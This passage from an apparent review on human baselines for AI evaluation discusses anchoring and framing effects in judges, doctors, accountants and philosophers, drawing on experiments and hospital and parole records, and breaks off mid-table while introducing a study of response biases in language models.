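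Publication bias probably inflates all these averages. Small studies give erratic results, and if journals mainly publish the ones that find an effect, the published average will be too high. Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which estimates how many small studies with weak results are missing and adds estimated results in their place. It added 14 effects to each set, lowering the averages from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62. These corrections are approximate, partly because the method works poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it does here. Even so, the corrected averages are far from zero.

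### Random numbers and the dice result

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of anchoring in all fields, covers 2,601 effects. The average effect is *g* = 0.825 (interval 0.765 to 0.884), where *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size. It remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect is "reduced (or null)" for several types of anchor, including random numbers, numbers that are merely present nearby, and numbers that measure something different from the answer.

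Such patterns across studies can mislead because studies with random anchors may differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem by varying task features within one preregistered experiment on 1,968 people. Anchors that were less informative about the answer had smaller effects. People who felt they knew more about the subject were also less affected, which somewhat supports the idea that expertise reduces anchoring.

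This fits poorly with the dice experiment, in which a random number had about as large an effect as the average anchor. At least three explanations are possible, and they are compatible with one another.

The dice experiment used a random number, but its design otherwise favored anchoring. The number was in months, like the answer, and participants had to treat it as a prosecutor's demand and judge whether it was too high. A number that happened to be on the page would probably have had less influence.

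Chance and selection could also explain much of the estimated effect's size. With 52 people in two equal groups, an effect has to reach about *d* = 0.56 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 85% too high. An estimate of 0.80 from such a study is therefore decent evidence of an effect but poor evidence of its size.

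A third possibility is that some participants thought the number mattered, since 21% did not call it irrelevant, but this can't be the whole explanation. The average gap between the two groups was about 2.5 months before rounding. If only those 21% had responded to the dice, they would have had to change their sentences by about 12 months each, and the sentences in the experiment ranged only from 1 to 12 months.

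A replication would help distinguish between these explanations, but no direct replication of the dice experiment appears to have been published. Attempts to replicate related findings have had mixed results. FORRT, an online catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication of the classic experiments on general-knowledge estimates under *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. Imhoff and Nickolaus report that the effects in that replication were two to three times larger than in the original. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records that two large preregistered attempts failed to reproduce the finding that numbers flashed too briefly to notice can act as anchors.

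The original explanation of the dice result is also in some doubt. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* reports a fourth study, in which incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one. That supports the theory that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. But the results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* are more consistent with another theory, that people start from the anchor and adjust too little.

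So an evaluator can't assume that legal professionals ignore random numbers, but shouldn't use *d* = 0.80 as the human baseline either. The true effect of an openly random number is probably smaller, and it likely depends on whether people have to compare the number with their answer. If a model shifts by 0.8 in response to dice, nobody yet knows whether experienced judges would shift less on the same case.

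### Why groups are easier to measure than individuals

Some judges may be more susceptible to anchoring than others, but researchers have had little success measuring individual susceptibility, even among laypeople. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchored questions. They calculated how close each person's answers stayed to the anchors, and checked whether people who stayed close on one question did the same on others. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

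A longer test can make up for weak questions, because errors tend to cancel out. The standard formula for the reliability of a test with *k* questions whose average correlation is *r* is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.126, six questions give a reliability of 0.46, and reaching 0.7, a common minimum, would take 17. In the few studies with better reliability, the scores mostly reflected a general tendency to give high estimates rather than susceptibility to anchors.

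This doesn't undermine the group results. Suppose a high anchor adds exactly two months to every judge's sentence. The effect is easy to detect in a large sample, but a test to identify the most susceptible judge will produce only noise because all the judges are equally susceptible. The same could happen if judges' susceptibility varied but changed from case to case. In both situations, a judge's other reasons for choosing a high or low sentence would cancel out across two large random groups but badly distort a score based on one judge's answers. Röseler and colleagues mention both possibilities and compare anchoring with other psychological effects that are large and robust in groups but poor for measuring differences between individuals.

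The data included no estimates from experts, so judges may differ from each other more consistently than laypeople do. Without evidence of that, a human baseline for anchoring should describe a group. An evaluator who sees one judge resist an anchor in one case learns almost nothing about whether that judge, or judges in general, would resist the next.

### From vignettes to courtrooms

Vignette experiments can establish cause because the researchers assign the anchors at random. If two groups of judges read the same file and differ only in the number they see, any difference in their decisions beyond chance must come from the number. Real cases rarely allow this comparison, because a prosecutor who demands a long sentence usually has a reason, which could also affect the judge's decision.

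Englich and her colleagues wrote the German case files with legal experts and included expert opinions and witness statements. Participants judged the files realistic and complete. Judges who read the same file still disagreed a great deal. Englich reports sentences from acquittal to fifteen months in the shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case. An effect of *d* = 0.80 between two equal groups accounts for about 14% of the variation in their answers, so most of the disagreement had causes other than the anchor.

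It is unclear whether anchoring shrinks as the material becomes more like a trial. In the studies with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found an effect of 0.55 for short descriptions and 0.43 for those over 1,000 words, but 1.10 for audio or video recordings. In the studies comparing high and low anchors, the effect was about 0.9 for all three formats. Real trials also contain many numbers, which might weaken the effect of any one of them. When there was a second number from the other side, the effect was smaller in the studies with a control group but larger in the high-versus-low studies.

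All these experiments lack other features of a court. The participants did not sit through a hearing or see the defendant, and their answers sent nobody to prison. A judge who writes "eight months" on a questionnaire at a conference doesn't have to justify choosing eight over five, or expect a higher court to review the decision. Having to give reasons or expecting a review might reduce the effect of an irrelevant number, or might only lead the judge to find better arguments for the same sentence.

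## Framing experiments with doctors and other experts

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tested whether describing a 10% death rate as a 90% survival rate changes which treatment people choose, including doctors, who know the two figures are equivalent. They asked 424 physicians, 238 patients with various chronic conditions and 491 graduate students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. The physicians were choosing as patients, not recommending a treatment to someone else.

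Some participants read how many of 100 people would have died by each date, and others read how many would still be alive. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reproduce the figures:

| Time | Surgery: dead or alive | Radiation: dead or alive |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 or 90 | 0 or 100 |
| By one year | 32 or 68 | 23 or 77 |
| By five years | 66 or 34 | 78 or 22 |

Surgery is more dangerous at first but saves more people in the long run. Across all participants, 75% chose surgery when they read about survival and 58% when they read about deaths. For physicians alone, *Puzzle*, a page on Statistics.com, gives 84% and 50%, though it calls them surgeons and McNeil and colleagues describe them as physicians. That 34-point gap is too large to be chance. Even if each percentage came from only a quarter of the physicians, the 95% interval for the gap would run from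 about 22 to 46 points.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether the treatments were named. All three groups found surgery more attractive when it was named. That effect is easier to defend than the effect of wording, because a physician who reads "surgery" can use knowledge that the table leaves out.

### Describing a fact and choosing a gamble

The surgery problem differs in structure from the disease problem, though the two are often grouped together. In the disease problem, one option has a certain outcome, and the "saved" wording makes that option more popular. Psychologists call this risky-choice framing. In the surgery problem, neither treatment has a certain outcome, and the survival wording makes people more willing to choose surgery, which carries the immediate risk. McNeil and colleagues suggested that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between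 100 and 90 survivors.

That explanation is closer to attribute framing, in which the same fact is described positively or negatively, as when beef is labeled by its lean or its fat content. In goal framing, a message stresses either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* (Piñon and Gambara) combined 51 studies with nearly 13,500 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.437 for risky choices, 0.260 for attributes and 0.444 for goals. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) found significant effects for all five kinds of medical framing it tested on 500 undergraduates.

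An evaluator who needs a human baseline should match the kind of framing as well as the kind of person. If a model rates a drug differently when the drug's success rate is restated as a failure rate, the evaluator should compare it with people who rated a drug, because people who chose between gambles may have shifted by a different amount and for different reasons.

### Adding up the deaths

An arithmetic mistake may explain part of the surgery result. In the mortality version, 10 people die during surgery, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. These totals are cumulative, but a reader who adds them gets 108 deaths among 100 patients, against 101 for radiation, and concludes that surgery kills more people. The survival version makes this mistake less likely, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

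Macchi and Zulato first gave the original wording to 150 students in Milan, a third of them studying medicine and a third statistics. Under the survival wording, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% under the mortality wording. The effect was significant in each group, and there was no sign that statistics students were less susceptible to it. Several participants remarked that the deaths added up to more than 100.

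The next experiment compared the original wording with a clearer one, in which 10 people die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With the original wording, 64.4% chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. With the clearer wording, the figures were 73.3% and 71.1%. In a third experiment, which used only mortality versions, 52% of participants thought the original numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% for each of two clearer formats.

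This is good evidence that the original wording misleads people, but it doesn't show that the clearer wording has no framing effect. There were only 45 people in each group, so the 95% interval for the 2-point gap is about ±19 points, which includes the 17-point gap that McNeil and colleagues found overall. Macchi and Zulato also did not recruit practising doctors, who presumably have more experience of cumulative death rates than students, so misreading may explain less of the physicians' shift.

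### Intelligence agents and accountants

The psychologist Valerie Reyna and her colleagues argue that expertise can increase framing effects. According to their fuzzy-trace theory, people remember both the exact numbers in a problem and its gist, or rough meaning, and experienced people rely more on gist. The exact numbers in the disease problem favour neither option. But the gist of the "saved" version is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favours the certain option, while in the "die" version it is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble.

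In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna and colleagues gave 30 framing problems to US intelligence agents, college students and other college-educated adults. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults fell in between. A manipulation based on fuzzy-trace theory made the students look as biased as the agents, which supports the theory's explanation.

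The sample of intelligence agents was small and mixed. *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reports a sample of 36 people, 16% of them administrative staff, alongside 63 students and 54 other adults. Agents also differ from students in age, selection and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of experience.

A larger study found no such reversal. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, tested 648 students and 259 certified public accountants with an average of 11 years in practice. Each person answered one problem worded as gains and one worded as losses. One of the two problems was the disease problem and the other was about business, so that participants would not notice the change of wording. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, which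 should have discouraged people from reading "200" as "at least 200".

Accountants chose the gamble 42.4% of the time under gain wording and 78.3% under loss wording, compared with 29.6% and 64.5% for students. Accountants gambled more overall, but the change in wording had a similar effect on both groups, about 36 points for accountants and 35 for students. Business problems produced slightly smaller effects than the disease problem in both groups, so working with money every day did not make accountants less susceptible to framing than students.

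Careful thinking didn't reduce the framing effect either. Participants took a three-question test in which the obvious answers are wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not the 10 cents that first comes to mind. The framing gap was 19 points among students who got no questions right and 44 points among those who got all three right. The accountants' gap showed no clear trend across test scores, at 33 points for the lowest scorers and 25 for the highest.

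These are averages, and about 49% of the accountants made the same choice both times, whether the certain option or the gamble. Among those who switched, 113 did so in the direction the framing effect predicts and 20 in the other direction. Because the two problems had different content, some of the switching and some of the consistency may have had nothing to do with wording.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

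Moral philosophers would seem even more likely to resist irrelevant changes, because they spend their careers checking whether their judgments about invented cases are consistent. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments.

Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, which Schwitzgebel describes in a 2012 blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*. In "Switch", a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one person. In "Push", you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing someone. People who have just condemned Push, however, tend to judge Switch more harshly.

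Philosophers were as sensitive to order as the two comparison groups. Order also appeared to affect which principles they endorsed. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate order and framing effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". They took about twice as long over each trolley case, with a median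 of 98 seconds on the first compared with 49 for the other participants, but their order and framing effects were no smaller.

The framing problems closely followed the disease problem, with either a disease or a nuclear accident threatening hundreds of people. Philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% for other academics. The difference between framings was 7 points larger for philosophers, with a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points, so philosophers might be slightly less sensitive to framing than other academics but are unlikely to be much less sensitive.

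Of the philosophers, 62% were familiar with framing effects, 13% claimed expertise on them and 26% said they already had a stable opinion, but none of these subgroups was clearly steadier than other philosophers. Specialists in ethics seemed, if anything, less steady. They rated the two trolley cases as morally equivalent 26% of the time when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a shift of 30 points, compared with 10 points for the remaining philosophers. With only 99 specialists, that difference was not statistically significant.

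The 2015 study did not replicate an earlier finding that order affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of the double effect. In 2015, 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. Order clearly affects philosophers' judgments of particular cases, but the evidence that it affects the principles they endorse is mixed.

### What defenders of expertise reply

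Before these experiments, philosophers often replied to studies of biased moral judgment with what is now called the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that almost all the studies had tested laypeople, and defenders argued that critics could not assume the results applied to trained philosophers. It was fair to put the burden of proof on the critics, and an evaluator who generalises from students to doctors has the same burden.

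Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) note that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be not just different from laypeople's but better, meaning less likely to depend on factors irrelevant to the truth. In their own experiments, philosophers' judgments depended on whether a case described the reader or somebody else as the person acting. The effect was about as large as in laypeople but went in the opposite direction.

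Defenders could still argue that experts are responding to something relevant, for example by reading "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because participants who had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. The earlier problem didn't change the wording of the new one, so a reading based on wording alone should have produced the same answers with or without it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation is possible.

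Another reply is that the experiments did not test people with enough expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have some sympathy with this reply. They would not expect the order of the cases to change the mind of Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of the philosophers who made the trolley problem famous. A minute and a half of thought is also far less than a philosopher gives to a published argument. But this reply applies only to the considered views of a few specialists. It is no reason to expect consistent answers from a typical expert filling in a questionnaire, which is how most human baselines are collected.

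### The usual size of the effect

Comparing these results with the wider literature requires a common unit. For two percentages, *d* can be approximated from the odds, meaning the share who chose an option divided by the share who did not:

*d* ≈ (√3/π) × ln(odds under one wording / odds under the other).

For the philosophers, the odds of choosing the gamble were 0.79/0.21 = 3.76 under the "die" wording and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 under the "saved" wording. The odds ratio is 8.0, its natural logarithm is 2.08, and *d* is about 1.1.

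| Group | Choice | Shares under the two wordings | Gap in points | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Surgery | 84% and 50% | 34 | 0.9 |
| Accountants | Gamble | 78% and 42% | 36 | 0.9 |
| Students compared with the accountants | Gamble | 65% and 30% | 35 | 0.8 |
| Philosophers | Gamble | 79% and 32% | 47 | 1.1 |
| Academics compared with the philosophers | Gamble | 83% and 43% | 40 | 1.0 |

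Most estimates for people in general are lower. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers found an average of about 0.3 across all kinds of framing. In 2014, Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project repeated the disease problem in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found about 0.6, roughly half the original effect. DeKay's experiment with the usual incomplete descriptions also gives about 0.6 by the formula above.

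The large effects seem to come from the problems and procedures rather than from greater sensitivity among experts, since the students and academics in the same studies also showed effects well above 0.6. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that Kühberger's meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. An evaluator should therefore compare experts, laypeople and models on the same problems.

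Some features of the task reliably shrink the framing effect. In DeKay's experiment, describing both sides of each outcome more than halved it. Changing the order in which people consider their options can also shrink it. According to query theory, people decide by asking themselves for reasons for one option and then the other, and the option they consider first gains an advantage. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing the order reduced the effect from *d* = 0.92 to 0.39, with about 1,700 people on each side of the comparison.

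### Where experts held steady

The clearest example of steadiness comes from a task doctors perform routinely. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, intensive-care doctors and patients' representatives predicted whether patients would leave hospital alive. Some questions were about the chance of surviving and others about the chance of dying.

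The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk of death than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Junior doctors scored 0.80 when asked about survival and 0.82 when asked about death. Senior doctors scored 0.85 and 0.79. The patients' representatives scored 0.69 when asked about survival, but their 0.56 when asked about death was no better than guessing.

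However, this measure depends only on how a forecaster ranks patients. If the question about dying made a doctor raise every patient's estimated risk by ten points, the ranking and the score would stay the same. The study therefore supports only the claim that wording did not ruin the doctors' ability to tell sicker patients from healthier ones. Their estimates may still have changed with the wording.

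Intensive-care doctors also learn fairly soon whether a patient survived, whereas philosophers never find out whether their answer to the trolley problem was right. Quick feedback or familiarity with the task could explain the difference equally well, and none of these experiments varied one without the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback is a more promising remedy than reflection, but they did not test it.

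There is more direct evidence on the effect of seeing both wordings. When philosophers and other academics answered a problem after a similar one with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards an even split. The framing effect did not shrink for accountants and students when the two problems were about different subjects, probably because they did not notice the connection. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people playing the role of doctors or patients chose surgery more often when they saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, than when they saw only mortality figures. Adding survival figures therefore offset at least some of the effect of the mortality wording, though the participants were not necessarily doctors.

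There is much less evidence on clinicians making real decisions. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency treatment before patients reach hospital, found only three studies that reported on framing. In one, researchers identified examples of framing in 5 of 10 interviews, which can suggest that it occurs but can't measure its effect.

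In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They expected negative wording to lead patients to choose more aggressive treatment, but found no significant link between the wording and either the treatment chosen or whether patients accepted the physician's recommendation. However, the physicians followed routines and tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, so the study had little variation in wording from which to detect an effect.

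## Evidence from hospital and court records

Hospital and court records show what professionals decide when the consequences are real, whereas the judges and doctors in the vignette experiments knew that nobody would go to prison or have surgery because of their answers. The records can also cover thousands of cases and often include what happened afterwards, so researchers can sometimes check whether a sensitivity did any harm.

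Nobody assigned the wording in these records at random. A nurse who describes two patients differently usually has a reason, and that reason may also affect their treatment. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences but not for unrecorded ones. Their conclusions are more reliable when a detail changes for a reason unrelated to the case, such as a patient having a birthday.

### What the triage nurse wrote

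*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US veterans' facilities between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had a diagnosis of heart failure and arrived short of breath. Both heart failure and a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung, can cause breathlessness.

Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example by writing "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure) instead of "SOB". Ly and colleagues tested whether this mention led doctors to anchor on heart failure. They use "anchoring" in the broader medical sense of relying too heavily on early information, numerical or not.

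| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
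| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

These figures adjust for the patient's age, medical history and recorded symptoms, and compare visits to the same doctor. The 30-day rates matter most for deciding whether the doctors made a mistake. Testing less would make sense if patients whose notes mentioned heart failure were less likely to have a clot, but the two groups had clots about equally often. Doctors tended to find the clots later when the note mentioned heart failure. In the unadjusted data, they found 2 of 43 clots (5%) during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure and 231 of 1,081 (21%) when it did not.

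The obvious objection is that a triage nurse's decision to mention heart failure could carry information, even though all these patients already had the diagnosis on record. Patients whose notes mentioned it were more likely than the others to have been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year (43.6% versus 25.5%). They were also less likely to have a fast heart rate (13.7% versus 21.2%) or recent cancer (12.8% versus 16.0%), both of which raise the suspicion of a clot. Walsh-Blackmore, who reviewed the study for the website JournalFeed, stresses these differences and adds that doctors also order some of the tests for reasons other than a suspected clot.

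Adjusting for the recorded differences reduced the testing gap only from 5.2 points to 4.6. Unrecorded differences could still matter, such as whether a patient was coughing up blood or had swollen legs. Ly and colleagues also can't rule out that patients told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure had flared up again, in which case the doctor may have been responding to the patient and not the note.

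The 30-day comparison also has limits. Its interval allows for a true clot rate about a fifth lower when the note mentioned heart failure, though testing was about a third lower. Ly and colleagues also assume that any clot found within 30 days was present during the visit, but some may have formed later, and others may have been missed because doctors tested less. The study is good evidence that doctors tested these patients less than their risk warranted, but weaker evidence that the note's wording was the cause.

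### Heart surgery before and after an 80th birthday

Age matters in deciding whether a patient should have heart surgery. But a patient who turned 80 last week is hardly frailer than one who will turn 80 next week, so the change from 79 to 80 is almost purely a surface feature.

Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, used this as a natural test. They examined records from 2006 to 2012 of heart attack patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Of the 4,426 patients who entered hospital in the two weeks before their 80th birthday, 7.0% had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3% of the 5,036 who entered in the two weeks after. The difference is 1.7 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 2.7), which means the patients who had just turned 80 were about a quarter less likely to have the operation.

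The proposed explanation is left-digit bias, the tendency to give the first digit of a number too much weight, which is also why shops charge $4.99 instead of $5.00. The design is much closer to random assignment than that of the triage study, because patients don't choose whether to have a heart attack just before or just after a birthday. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, and clinical guidelines did not recommend less surgery from age 80. Olenski and colleagues found no such gap around the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd or 83rd birthdays, which counts against a gradual effect of ageing.

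The later group is 14% larger, however, although heart attacks should be about equally common on either side of a birthday. That difference is far too big to be chance, and counting the birthday itself as part of the later period would explain only about half of it. If turning 80 somehow affected which patients entered the data, the groups could differ in ways that the records don't show.

Deaths within 30 days were also higher after the birthday, at 19.8% compared with 17.7%. The missing operations can't fully explain this, because even if each one would have saved a life, they would account for only 1.7 of the 2.1 extra deaths per 100 patients. The remainder could be chance, since the interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 3.7, or doctors may have treated the older group less aggressively in other ways. Gene Emery reported in a news article that the difference in deaths had faded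 after a year, and that the study did not check whether patients who missed surgery received stents, small tubes that hold an artery open.

In *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, Shurtz (2022) studied how intensively Israeli primary care doctors examined patients around birthdays ending in zero. He found no evidence of left-digit bias in ordinary visits where the doctor had clear information about the patient. But when doctors saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they were more likely to order basic tests for those just past the birthday. The human baseline may therefore depend on how well the doctor knows the patient, even for one surface feature and one profession.

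### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known study of this kind, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges, who had an average of 22.5 years' experience. The judges stopped for a morning snack and for lunch, which split each day into three sessions. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are.

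A prisoner's place in the queue should matter as little as the order of options in a survey question. But the study can show an effect of order only if stronger and weaker cases were equally likely to come first. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order depended on when lawyers arrived and the judges knew nothing about the next case.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in 2011 after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reports that in their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that order still predicted rulings after they controlled for legal representation,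 but they did not report whether the effect shrank.

Legal representation alone can't explain the original result. Even if everyone at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, not from 65% to almost zero. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first, which would make the fall steeper.

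Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, questioned the size of the reported fall in favorable rulings. A fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to *d* = 1.96, about twice the effect on physicians of describing outcomes in terms of survival rather than mortality. A replication project in 23 laboratories found that mental fatigue had an average effect of only *d* = 0.04.

Glöckner showed that careful time management could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits and grants 36% of requests, but doesn't start a case that would run past the end of a 60-minute session. When five minutes remain, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases that fit, the share of favourable rulings is

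(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.043 / 0.338 ≈ 13%.

The approval rate therefore drops from 36% to 13% even though the judge is no stricter. The postponed cases, which are more often favourable, then come first in the next session and raise its approval rate.

This judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Glöckner also simulated a judge without that foresight. He left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph, and made consecutive rulings slightly similar. He still found a fall of about 15 points. He estimated that time management could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points. It could not easily explain why the real judges were so lenient at the start of the day, so he left open the possibility that fatigue had a smaller effect.

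Newer data support a smaller effect. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, analysed 804 rulings from newly collected records of the same parole system. The approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. After adjustment, each place further back in the queue lowered a prisoner's chances of approval by 1.4 percentage points.

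Meier and colleagues also tested the critics' explanations. The decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers. If Glöckner's explanation were right, cases at the start of a session would be longer than those at the end, but they were not noticeably longer. The decline shrank but did not disappear when the researchers removed the first three or last three cases.

How the order of cases was set is still unclear. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, which is hard to reconcile with the 2011 account that it depended on when lawyers arrived. Prisoners in the first three places were also 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, which should not happen in a random order. Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) quotes Rachlinski, who worked on the American anchoring experiments, as wanting to see the result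 in another group of judges. The new data come from the same system, so they don't provide that.

### Hungry judges in arguments for AI

Chatziathanasiou objects to how writers on law and technology use the parole study. When critics warn that an algorithm may be biased, supporters often reply that human judges are harsher when hungry, which makes any automated aid look more attractive by comparison. He argues that if Israeli legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of this study, they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also worries that exaggerated claims damage trust in the courts.

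His own conclusion that there is no "hungry judge" effect is too strong given the results from Meier and colleagues, but the warning doesn't depend on it. An effect of uncertain size and cause is a poor reason to replace judges, particularly if a better schedule or an extra break would solve the problem. Someone arguing from human robustness can make the opposite mistake and make a model look bad by exaggerating how consistent people are.

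### Demands and awards in real trials

Anchoring is harder to detect in real awards because plaintiffs with worse injuries tend to ask for more. Suppose plaintiffs with broken arms ask for $100,000 and get $50,000, while those with spinal injuries ask for $1 million and get $500,000. The awards rise with the demands, but they might do so even if the jurors never heard the demands. Bystranowski and colleagues cite six observational studies as support for anchoring in real rulings, but a correlation between demands and awards in such a study would not by itself establish anchoring.

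One of the six, *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011), offers more than a correlation. It examined how jurors discussed the lawyers' figures during deliberations in 31 real cases. The jurors often criticized these figures. They reacted more negatively to demands for pain and suffering than to demands based on more objective evidence, and the pain and suffering demands influenced them less.

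This is surprising if anchors work mainly by filling a gap in people's knowledge, because jurors have no bill or payslip on which to base an award for pain. In the experiments, Bystranowski and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that a number's relevance affects its influence. If real jurors are more discerning, it may be because they hear both sides and have to defend a figure to one another. However, the study included only cases in which the jury awarded damages, so it would miss any case in which an outrageous demand led the jury to award nothing.

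### Smaller effects in hospitals than in vignettes

The odds formula given earlier for *d* can put the hospital and parole results on the same scale as the framing experiments.

| Feature | Decision | Rates | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure in the triage note | Test for a lung clot | 13.4% and 8.8% | 0.3 |
| Just past an 80th birthday | Bypass surgery | 7.0% and 5.3% | 0.2 |
| Late in a session, 2011 study | Request granted | 65% and 5% | 2.0 |
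| Late in a session, newer data | Parole granted | 60% and 30% | 0.7 |

Like the experiments, the records show that experienced professionals' decisions can vary with features that should not matter. But the two hospital effects are much smaller than the effect of 0.9 for physicians who read about survival or deaths in a vignette. The parole figures are larger partly because they compare the start and end of a session, and most prisoners appeared in between.

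A doctor with a real patient has an examination, test results and colleagues to draw on, so a single phrase or digit may have less influence than it does on a one-page questionnaire. The features studied in the two settings also differ, and nobody has tested the same doctors on the same feature in both. The hospital figure can't be used directly as a human baseline for an evaluator who changes a patient's age from 79 to 80 in a prompt, because the 1.7-point gap is an average over thousands of patients, most of whom would not have had bypass surgery at either age. If the prompt describes a borderline case, doctors, like the model, might shift by much more than 1.7 points.

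## Comparisons that rely on earlier human studies

The cheapest way to compare a model with people is to test only the model and take the human result from published research. An evaluator can then collect thousands of model answers without recruiting anyone. But the comparison is sound only if people would respond to the material given to the model as they did to the material in the original study, and an evaluator who tests no people can't check that.

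### Five survey biases and three kinds of misspelling

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues applied this method on a large scale in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024). They took opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and built 2,578 pairs, each with an original and an altered version. In 739 pairs, the change was one that earlier research had found to shift people's answers.

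| Change to the question | What people tend to do | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
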